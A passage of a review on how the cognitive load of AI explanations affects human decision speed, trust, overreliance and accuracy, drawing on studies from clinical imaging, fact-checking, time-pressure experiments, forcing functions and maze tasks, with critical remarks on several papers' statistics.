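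Participants with these pictures identified the problem 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. They also reported significantly lower workload on the unweighted NASA-TLX. But they were not significantly faster, averaging 3.55 minutes per scenario compared with 3.68 minutes for the others.

Those times include reading about the scenario, watching the video, looking at the images and writing a short account of the reasoning, as well as choosing an answer. The extra pictures couldn't shorten the video, and they gave people four more images to look at, so they may have helped people think faster without shortening the whole task. The published averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% confidence interval from 48 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower, so a useful saving is still possible. The true interval is probably wider because each person contributed four of the times.

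A larger experiment found that the effect on time depended on the task. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries three tasks using data from a simulated factory. Some explored the data on a dashboard of charts, while others questioned a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the other two required combining more information. Managers completed the NASA-TLX after each task.

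| Task | Extra workload with the dashboard (95% confidence interval) | Time with the chatbot (seconds) | Time with the dashboard (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.74 (1.23 to 2.25) | 81 | 118 |
| Middle | 0.91 (0.43 to 1.40) | 209 | 181 |
| Hardest | 0.78 (0.29 to 1.26) | 380 | 339 |

The workload figures are on the statistical model's own scale, so only their direction and relative size are easy to interpret. The chatbot's workload advantage shrank as the tasks became more complex. Figliè and colleagues write that it disappeared, but none of their intervals includes zero. Managers with the chatbot were also clearly faster on the easiest task, but this advantage disappeared on the other two. There they took 28 and 41 seconds longer on average, differences that could be due to chance.

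The study compared an AI chatbot with a dashboard that did not use AI, rather than two explanations of the same advice. The easiest task always came first, so the chatbot's early advantage may partly reflect the time people needed to learn the dashboard. Even so, the two harder tasks show that a tool can lower load without saving time.

One reason is that some delays take little mental effort. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 40 pairs of students researched topics such as air pollution while messaging each other. They used Google, a search tool inside the chat, or one of two AI assistants. They rated the work as less mentally demanding and less effortful with either assistant than with Google. But they messaged for longer, an average of 19.3 and 20.5 minutes with the two assistants compared with 16.1 minutes with Google.

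In interviews, 23 of the 80 students called one of the assistants slow, and 13 found its clarifying questions burdensome. Waiting for an answer takes time but uses little working memory. The students still rated that assistant 5.7 out of 7 for saving them time, and they felt less rushed with it than with Google, so feeling that a tool saves time is weak evidence that it does. Gong and colleagues timed how long the pairs kept talking, and a pair might have talked longer because the discussion was useful, so the longer sessions weren't necessarily a failure.

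### Three ways to be fast

A physician can decide faster with an AI explanation because it is easier to read, because it makes the advice easier to check, or because the physician accepts the advice without reading the explanation. For example, putting the outline on the original X-ray makes the explanation easier to read, but the physician may be just as likely to accept a wrong classification. If the outline encloses a shoulder bone, the physician can also check the classification faster and more effectively.

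A physician who accepts the classification without looking at the outline may be just as fast and report just as little effort. To tell the three cases apart, researchers need to know what happens when the advice is wrong.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had people judge whether difficult factual claims were true. One group read a short explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), another read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw only the claim.

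| What people read | Minutes per claim | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | Not given | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 2.53 | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 1.01 | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The explanation saved a minute and a half per claim with no loss of overall accuracy. Much of that saving must come from having less to read. The ten passages totaled about 1,880 words, and people spent too little time on them to have read every word carefully. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who saw only the claim. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which Si and colleagues take as a further sign that people weren't telling them apart.

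ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, and newer models make fewer mistakes. If people still responded to right and wrong answers as they did in 2023, the explanations would lead to more correct decisions than the passages whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. Reading the explanations can therefore be both faster and more accurate overall, even though people are often misled when the AI is wrong.

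Later studies of students also found that using AI alone was fast. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), students who used only GPT took about 19 minutes to complete academic tasks, those who used only Google took 24, and those who used both took 30 but were the most accurate. *Search in Transition* (2026) reports the same order for English test problems, with times of 24, 31 and 35 minutes. Using a second source takes longer but gives people a chance to catch errors in the first.

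People also seem to skip explanations when they see no reason to question the advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, and they spent much less time on the suggestion and its explanation when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save time if the person and the AI tend to make different mistakes. If both find the same cases hard, their agreement is less reassuring, and by skipping the explanation the person may miss an error they share with the AI.

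People can take longer over a decision without being more careful. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with several kinds of written explanation. People took much longer with the most persuasive kind, although their times varied widely. The explanations made people rely more on the AI, but mostly when its predictions were wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed. The extra time may have gone into reading the argument rather than checking it.

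### Decisions under time pressure

Time pressure makes people decide faster, but it also increases their cognitive load. In experiments that impose time pressure, higher load can therefore go with shorter decision times, the opposite of what we would expect if lower load made decisions faster. These experiments also show how people save time when they have to.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. Some worked without AI. Others saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation, either from the start or only after giving their own answer. The rest got a random mix of these arrangements. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and otherwise recommended one that was wrong or less effective. Participants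 worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with a countdown showing the recommended 60 seconds per alien.

When people saw the recommendation from the start, the timers cut their average time from 76 to 41 seconds. Their overreliance, which here included following second-best advice, rose from 41% to 59%. But their accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, while the score of people without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Following the AI more often was therefore a fairly good way to cope with the deadline, even though they accepted more poor advice.

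Swaroop and colleagues also report that people who overrelied more were quicker. This result is uncertain because the correlations they print, −0.04 and −0.02, are far too weak to give the reported p-values of below 0.001 in groups of this size. Either the correlations or the p-values must be wrong, or the figures are not correlations.

In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who started without timers sped up when the timers appeared and stayed fast once the timers were gone. So a person's decision time can reflect a habit from earlier tasks as well as the demands of the current one.

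Experts also rely on AI more when short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The experts gave the AI's estimates more weight under the limit. They didn't abandon correct judgments for wrong advice more often (this happened about 7% of the time), but the resulting errors were larger. In *PaperTrail* (2026), which tested an interface for checking AI answers against research papers, one participant reported relying more on the AI and checking less because time was short.

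However, Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and his coauthors review, found that people usually relied on the AI less if they had little time to revise an answer they had already given. The results may differ because people under time pressure choose the quickest option, which can be to accept the AI's answer if they have none yet, or to keep their own if they do.

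### How equal averages can hide overreliance

Without timers, two groups in the alien experiment averaged 76 seconds per decision. The group that always saw recommendations from the start followed 41% of the poor ones, and the group with a mix of arrangements followed 50%. That difference was not significant, but groups with the same average time could differ much more in how often they follow poor recommendations.

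In the invented example below, two groups of physicians each judge 20 X-rays with an AI that is right on 15 of them. Both groups follow all the correct advice.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the AI is right | 50 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average time when the AI is wrong | 90 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average time over all 20 X-rays | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
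| Correct decisions | 19 of 20 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Group A's average is (15 × 50 + 5 × 90) / 20 = 60 seconds, the same as group B's. Physicians in group A handle correct advice quickly and slow down when something looks wrong. Those in group B spend the same time on every X-ray, much as Si's participants did with right and wrong explanations. An experimenter who reported only the overall average would conclude that the groups work the same way.

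Reporting decision times separately for right and wrong advice would reveal the difference, but researchers also need to report accuracy for each. Swaroop and his coauthors describe a clinical annotation study by Levy and colleagues in which people spent more time on cases where the AI was wrong and were still less accurate on them. The participants may have noticed a problem without being able to solve it.

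The same separation matters when a new display saves time. Suppose group A gets a simpler explanation and then spends 50 seconds on every X-ray. The average falls from 60 seconds to 50, and the physicians may well report less effort. All of the time saved comes from the five X-rays on which the AI was wrong. If the physicians still catch four of the five errors, the explanation has made checking easier, but if they catch only one, it has made them faster by making them stop checking.

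## Does lower load raise trust, and is the trust deserved?

Making an explanation easier to use sometimes raises people's trust in an AI system, but researchers have not shown that lower cognitive load is the reason. The source of the load also matters. A confusing outline on an X-ray gives a physician a reason to think less of the program. If the physician understands the outline but has a ringing phone and three patients waiting, that load is no reason to think less of the program, and it may even lead the physician to accept the program's classification because there is no time to reach an independent one. The assumption that lower load raises trust is about load from the explanation, but many experiments on load and trust use extra tasks or deadlines instead.

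### Load from the explanation

Placing an explanation over an image instead of apart from it changes the load while keeping the information almost the same. In *Designing for Confidence*, Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022) varied this placement using photographs of everyday things, such as elephants and cars. A neural network named what was in each photograph. The explanation used a cloud of points, a heatmap or an outline to mark the parts that had counted toward the network's answer, either over the photograph or on a black background. In an online experiment, 206 people rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that the network would correctly identify the next, similar picture.

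People's confidence averaged 5.01 with the marks over the photograph and 4.55 with the marks on black. The network was wrong about 22% of the time with every format, so the extra 0.46 points did not reflect a difference in accuracy. People were also 0.98 points more confident after the network answered correctly than after it answered wrongly, about twice the effect of the marks' position. But anyone can tell when a network has misidentified an elephant, while a physician looking at an ambiguous X-ray often can't tell whether the program is wrong.

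In a second experiment, an eye tracker measured the pupils of 19 people doing a similar task. Their pupils widened less when the marks were over the photograph, which suggests lower load. In a preliminary paper on this experiment, Hudon and colleagues (2021) reported that people with lower load were more confident. But Karran and colleagues tested for mediation and found no sign that the marks' position affected confidence by changing load. They concluded that load alone does not explain the effect.

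Nineteen people are too few to settle this. The 95% confidence interval for the part of the effect that passes through load runs from −0.89 to 0.41 points, so it includes effects about as large as the whole difference in the online experiment. The black backgrounds may also have widened people's pupils without adding load. The researchers checked brightness with a light sensor, but it gave almost the same reading for an idle screen (1.59 lux) as for the explanations (1.61 to 1.67 lux), so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference that affects pupils.

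The least cluttered explanation did not produce the most confidence. On a black background, confidence was about 0.2 points higher with the cloud of points than with the heatmap or the outline, although the cloud contained the most detail and, according to Karran and colleagues, put people under high load. They suggest that people could make out a shape in the points, such as a monkey's head, while the other two formats were too abstract to recognize. Over the photograph, the three formats produced about equal confidence. Similarly, the 22 doctors in Chu and colleagues' experiment did not place the most trust in the format with the lowest load.

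Simplifying an explanation can lower trust if people notice what is missing. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations on paper. The recommender combined 100 decision trees, each testing several features of the music. One group's explanations replaced all the trees with a rule about a single feature, such as loudness. Another group saw a sample of the real trees and a full description of the system. The researchers expected this to overload people, but most of this group gave high trust scores. The three lowest scores came from the group with the single-feature rules. One person in that group said of loudness, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that."

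These people were right to be suspicious, since the rules misrepresented how the recommender worked. But each group had only four or five members, and the scores measured trust in the explanations, not in the recommender. It is also unclear whether the simple rules were easier to use. According to the abstract, they increased mental demand, but the results section combines mental demand, effort and frustration with perceived benefits in one score, and the group with the simple rules had the best score.

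Trust can also change without a change in mental demand. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian and colleagues had 28 clinicians classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with the AI's classification. Later rounds introduced the AI's probabilities, then the location of the suspected tumor, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. All the clinicians went through these conditions in the same order. Their ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly between the four AI conditions, although stress was higher when the location first appeared.

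When the AI gave a confidence score below 90%, clinicians trusted it 0.16 points less on a five-point scale than when it gave no score (p = 0.023). With high scores, trust was 0.10 points higher than with no score, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.169). The abstract nevertheless states that high scores substantially increased trust, and that they reduced accuracy.

The accuracy results probably contain an error. The paper reports that high scores lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which was significant (p = 0.020), and that low scores lowered it by 8.7 points, which was not (p = 0.675). For both to be true, the estimate for low scores would have to be about 30 times as uncertain as the estimate for high scores, yet the two estimates are about equally uncertain for trust, agreement and time. Two of the numbers were probably swapped. If the percentages were swapped, high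 scores lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, which would strongly support the researchers' warning about overreliance. If the p-values were swapped, the significant fall came with low scores. In either case, the scores may not have caused the difference, because the images without scores always came first and the AI was probably less confident about the harder images.

High load may also reduce people's use of a system without reducing their trust in it. Choudhury and colleagues, cited by Rezaeian and her coauthors, found that higher workload reduced people's intention to use an AI-based calculator for blood use in healthcare. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes that people given too much information stop engaging mainly because they feel less in control. If so, simpler explanations could increase use without changing trust.

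### Why easy explanations can seem credible

Processing fluency is how easily people take in information. Fluent information tends to feel more credible, whether or not it is right. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones.

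It is often reasonable to trust a statement more because it is easy to process. Familiar statements are easier to process, and a statement that someone has met many times from good sources is more likely to be true than one they have never met. But ease is not a good reason for trust when it comes from the design of a display. For example, a physician may find a program more convincing because it draws a crisp outline, even though it can draw one around the wrong part of the lung.

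Processing fluency could therefore mean that easier explanations do raise trust, but that the added trust is undeserved. It may explain why people were more confident when the marks lay over the photograph. However, that position also makes it easier to check whether the network used the elephant or the trees behind it, which is a good reason to be more confident. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing people's confidence in right and wrong answers. If the marks were persuasive only because they were easy to read, they should raise confidence in both, whereas if they helped people check, they should raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. Karran and colleagues averaged the effect of position over right and wrong answers, so their results fit either explanation.

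People may also prefer an easy explanation that does not tell them enough. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of the data used to train a model. Participants preferred the summaries because they found them comfortable. But those who could open a detailed explanation step by step took in far more content, and reported about as much load as those who read summaries. Designers may therefore be able to keep an explanation comfortable without removing the details people need to judge the system.

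### Load from other tasks and deadlines

People sometimes rely on AI more when load comes from outside the explanation. In De Marco, Indraccolo and colleagues' *Trust in AI Under Pressure* (2025), people answered 36 questions on entertainment, practical matters such as law and medicine, and moral dilemmas. For each, they chose between an answer labeled as an AI's and one labeled as a human expert's. People who had to remember eight digits while deciding chose the AI-labeled answers more often.

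De Marco and colleagues measured choices, which are closer to reliance than to trust, though they call the result an increase in trust. Participants chose between an AI and a human expert, so the experiment doesn't show whether people under load would follow an AI over their own judgment. Because the labels were random, the AI's answers were on average as good as the expert's, so the experiment also can't show whether the extra reliance was a mistake. The conference abstract doesn't report the number of participants or the effect size.

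In a similar experiment, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling users’ algorithm trust*, had 51 students estimate weights with an algorithm's advice, under different levels of cognitive load and time pressure. Higher load did not significantly change how much the students used the advice. Time pressure made them use it more, but afterwards they rated the algorithm as less trustworthy. They may have followed the algorithm because they had no time to think, and then felt uneasy about having done so.

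US Army aviators' stated trust, whether in technology generally or in the system they were using, also did not predict whether they accepted prompts to automate a task. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 aviators handled four simulated flight tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. They could automate any task at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped too low. The higher they rated their workload, the more likely they were to accept a prompt (p < 0.001).

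The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. They may not have noticed the difference, since each trial lasted only about five minutes. Using the automation improved their scores but did not lower their workload ratings. The results show that busy people can accept help without trusting it more, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use, and the automation gave no explanations.

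Load can also change how people respond to information about an AI's advice. In *Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust* (2017), 42 people saw predictions with or without information about the predictions' uncertainty. Adding the information raised trust when load was low and lowered it when load was high. The researchers think people under high load lacked the mental resources to process it. A display that helps a physician judge the program on a quiet afternoon might therefore make judging it harder during a busy night shift.

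These experiments mostly measure trust or reliance at one level of load. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how people update their trust from one decision to the next, and presents evidence that load affects some ways of updating but not others. For example, a busy physician might still lose trust after learning that a diagnosis was wrong, but miss a reason for doubt that was already in the outline. Average trust could then stay the same even though the physician was worse at judging individual cases.

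| Study | Source of load | Effect on behavior | Effect on stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marco and colleagues | Remembering eight digits | Chose AI answers over human experts' more often | Not measured separately |
| Yang and colleagues | Cognitive load | No significant change in use of advice | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Time pressure | Used advice more | Lower afterwards |
| Ranes and colleagues | Several flight tasks at once | Accepted prompts more when workload was higher | Did not predict acceptance |
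| *Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust* | Higher load while using predictions | Not reported | Uncertainty information raised trust under low load and lowered it under high load |

None of the experiments in the table shows that making an explanation easier would raise trust. De Marco found that people relied on AI more when their load was higher, which runs against the general claim that lower load raises trust.

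### When trust lowers effort

People who trust a system may put less effort into working with it, so low workload and high trust could be correlated because trust lowers workload. Saito and Yamada (2026), in *Performance Trust in AI Reduces Cognitive Workload*, had 23 employees generate images for business proposals. The employees wrote prompts in one condition and only pressed a button in the other. They could retry up to five times for each theme, and then rated their workload by marking how much fuel was left in an imaginary tank. They also rated how much they trusted the system to perform well.

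Higher trust was associated with lower workload (correlation −0.40). Trust accounted for about 16% of the variation in workload. Saito and Yamada suggest that people who trust the system are less uncertain about what it will do, so they monitor and correct it less.

Despite the title, the study doesn't show that trust reduces workload, because the researchers measured trust but did not change it. The quality of the images could have affected both. Someone who needs five retries has more work to do, and more reason to doubt the system, than someone who gets a good image on the first attempt. Of the eight trust ratings, "capable" had the strongest correlation with workload, which fits this explanation just as well as the one Saito and Yamada prefer.

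Other evidence supports the reverse direction. Ranes and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2019), who found that people reported more workload as they lost trust in an unreliable automated system. If the extra work was checking the system's output, it was probably worthwhile. A designer who saw only the higher workload might simplify the display to win back trust that people had been right to withdraw.

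Lower cognitive load does not always come with higher trust. In *Collaboration Satisfaction in Human–AI Teams*, 100 people worked either in teams that included an AI or in all-human teams. The teams with an AI had lower cognitive load but also less trust.

### Clinicians' trust in explained AI

Studies of clinicians disagree on whether explanations raise trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* and included ten. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on factors such as their complexity and coherence.

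The evidence for higher trust is weaker than the count suggests. In one of the five positive studies, Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians and found that those who considered AI results easier to explain or understand were more inclined to trust them, but this is a correlation between two opinions. In another, Evans and colleagues asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% agreed. A third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. The studies that found no effect also vary in quality, and one had only two physicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias in all ten studies as moderate or moderate to high.

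Explanations can improve decisions without raising trust. In one of the larger studies, Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians chest X-rays, some with annotations that explained the advice. The annotations improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not radiologists, but had no significant effect on radiologists' diagnoses. In both groups, they had little or no effect on trust or on physicians' confidence in their final diagnoses.

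Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 medical practitioners who prescribe or review chemotherapy. Explanations made them more willing to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them recognize the incorrect ones. Participants skipped long or repetitive explanations, and several were reluctant to use the tool because some decisions were so hard to understand. Shorter explanations might have overcome that reluctance, but would not on their own have helped anyone find the errors.

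*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) also found no increase in trust. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with an AI's estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of images the AI had learned from. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5 when explanations were added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some clinicians found the explanations confusing or noticed that the AI did not judge images as they did. Clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39.

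### When more trust helps

Whether more trust would be good depends on how accurate the AI is and how people already use it. In the fetal age experiment, the clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimates, and to 14.3 with explanations as well, although the second improvement was not significant. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. When they had explanations, they relied on it too little about twice as often as they relied on it too much. More trust would have been deserved in that experiment. But the clinicians had not trained to estimate age by eye, so experts doing familiar work might need to rely on an AI much less.

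For a decision with two possible answers, the effect of greater reliance is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of the AI's advice that is right. Suppose that a new display makes people trust the AI more, so that they follow *r* percentage points more of its right advice and *w* percentage points more of its wrong advice. Then

change in correct decisions = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *w*

In an invented example, an AI is right on 80% of X-rays. Physicians follow 70% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. An easier display raises both figures by 10 percentage points. The share of correct decisions rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points, so the extra trust helps even though physicians are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

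Now suppose that the physicians already follow 98% of the right advice. Even if the new display raises this to 100%, it might also raise the share of wrong advice they follow from 40% to 60%. The change would then be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2.4 percentage points. The AI is as accurate as before, but the physicians were already accepting nearly all of its right advice, so the extra trust mostly leads them to accept more of its errors.

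Trust is most useful when it varies with the quality of the advice. A physician who knows that a program is right 80% of the time has the right amount of trust on average, but still doesn't know which X-rays to check. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how well trust distinguishes levels of a system's capability. The people judging photographs had some resolution, because their confidence fell by 0.98 points after a wrong answer. An easier explanation improves resolution if it helps a physician see that the outline encloses a shoulder bone, but an outline that is just pleasant to look at may raise trust without improving resolution.

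People could believe they can tell when to trust an AI and still trust it too much, so asking them is not enough to measure whether their trust is deserved. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* distinguishes how well people's trust matches a system's performance from how well they believe it does, and hypothesizes that people who believe their trust is well matched rely on AI more. A cognitive forcing function, such as asking physicians for their own answer first, is meant to make people examine the advice whatever they believe about their own judgment.

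## When does making people think harder improve their decisions?

Making people think harder improves their decisions when the AI is wrong fairly often and they can recognize its errors. A display that requires less thought can bring the same improvement if it makes the AI's advice easier to check.

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision, for example by asking for the physician's own answer first. Before doctors had AI advice, they used checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to rule out an alternative diagnosis for the same purpose. Designers of AI systems use forcing functions because people often don't study the explanations they are given. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When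 You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

### Forcing people to consider the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions on 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the photographs. In the rest, it failed to recognize that ingredient and recommended removing another. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized, so an attentive person could notice that, say, rice was missing from the list.

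Some designs showed the advice and explanation immediately. The forcing functions made people click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them. Each person tried two designs, assigned at random. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient to remove, with ratings from 1 to 5.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
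| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | Not applicable | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, and when the AI was wrong, they made people right more than three times as often. But people without any AI did much better on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right on about 67% of meals with forcing and about 72% with immediate advice, and this drop canceled out most of the gain.

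The experiment is weaker evidence about load. Forcing functions are meant to make people put in more effort, but participants found the task no more difficult with them, although they rated the systems as significantly more complex. The difficulty question measures how demanding the task felt, not how much effort people put in. The results therefore show that interrupting people helps them catch errors, but not that a higher load does.

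Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked and trusted the most effective designs least. The average differences in trust and preference were not significant, so this conclusion rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted or liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. Those who found the task harder also did better when the AI was wrong, but worse when it was right, much as in Cau and Spano's loan experiment. These correlations don't show that a design has to be unpleasant to work, because someone who distrusts AI for any reason will reject more of its wrong advice.

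People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, called their need for cognition. The researchers split participants at the median and concluded that forcing functions mostly helped the half who enjoy it more. But when the AI was wrong, both halves improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% correct in this half and from 9% to 26% in the other. The gain was significant in one half (2% to 11%) but not the other (3% to 6%) only when participants also had to pick the best replacement, and that alone doesn't show that the two gains differ.

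Forcing functions have not always worked in later experiments. *AI Watchdog*, a 2026 paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It reports that three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Which questions help

The effect of a forcing function may depend on what it makes people think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI plans for writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five GPT-4o plans and drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

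One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group just clicked a button to continue. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the error.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, and the difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008). But none of the three groups with questions differed significantly from the control group. Workload, measured with the NASA-TLX without its physical scale, also did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39).

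When participants rated the forcing function separately from the task, they did find answering both questions more mentally demanding than answering the assumptions question alone (p = 0.01). They also rated the combination as more helpful than either question alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance without adding load. A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. It gives the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But this analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups, and also reverses which tasks were easier. Most likely, the statistical model predicted inaccurate feedback and the researchers read it as predicting accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions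 question more than halved the odds of inaccurate feedback, which would be the study's best evidence for their conclusion.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared several kinds of added information and questions. Its 108 participants chose which of two meals would keep a diabetic person's blood sugar more stable. For each pair, they chose on their own, saw the AI's choice and could change their answer, then received one of six kinds of support and could change it again. Answering before seeing the AI's choice is one of the forcing functions that Buçinca tested, so the experiment measured what support added beyond the effect of answering first.

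The published counts show that the AI was right 77.5% of the time. On their own, people were right 65% of the time, and 68% after seeing the AI's choice. In the 203 cases where they had first been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 94 times (46%).

Showing confidence levels for both the AI and the user improved accuracy (p = 0.004). Reflective questions did not (p = 0.302), nor did asking people to rate their own confidence and the AI's (p = 0.674). The paper is inconsistent about which explanations improved performance. According to the abstract, text explanations did, but according to part of the results section, visual ones did.

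Chen and colleagues suggest that the less successful kinds of support demanded too much thought. They calculated an information load for each kind, ranging from 0.60 for confidence levels to 1.97 for reflective questions. But rating one's own confidence had no detectable effect, despite a lower load (1.20) than text explanations (1.52) or visual ones (1.75). So whichever type of explanation improved accuracy had the higher load. People's own ratings also did not differ significantly between kinds of support (p = 0.263), although those ratings combined cognitive load with how consistent the AI seemed. With only 18 people per kind of support, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

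A simpler explanation is that the confidence levels, unlike the questions, gave people a clue about which advice to doubt. That clue may have been unrealistically good. The researchers estimated the user's chance of being right by asking a language model that had the correct answer in its instructions, which no working system would have.

### Making advice cheaper to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) make the main argument for lowering effort. They argue that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people had little reason to use it.

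Whether an explanation reduces overreliance depends on the effort needed to check the AI's answer, not on the total load of the display. Suppose that a program misclassifies one X-ray in five, and that a physician would spend up to ten minutes to avoid one wrong diagnosis. If checking catches every error, it is worth up to two minutes per X-ray, so a physician who needs five minutes to check will tend to accept the classification. An outline that cuts the check to one minute should reduce overreliance, while one that is pleasant to read but leaves the check at five minutes would reduce load without making the physician more likely to check.

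The researchers tested this argument in five maze studies with 731 participants in total. Participants had to find which of four exits connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. In the basic explanation, a line traced the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line.

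In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. When they saw only the suggested exit, they overrelied more on medium mazes than on small ones. Adding the line made no clear difference on small or medium mazes but reduced overreliance on large ones. It also improved accuracy on large mazes, according to an exploratory analysis. Solving a small maze takes about as long as checking the suggested exit, so the line saves little work, but in a large maze it saves a long search.

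The second study replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right." People overrelied more with the directions than with the line, in both medium and large mazes, and the directions were no better than no explanation. Both formats describe the same path, but the reader has to trace the written one through the maze. This study comes much closer than Herm's experiment to changing the load while keeping the information the same, and the less demanding format led to better decisions. A weakness is that the researchers compared a new group, recruited for the written directions, with people from the first study.

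The third study made errors even easier to see. In one version the line stopped at the wall, and in another it crossed the wall and turned blue. Nobody followed wrong advice when the line turned blue, but only 15 people saw that version and each saw about three errors, so the true rate of overreliance could be a few percent. The blue line also practically labels the AI's answer as wrong. A real system could not do that reliably, and if it could, it would correct the answer instead.

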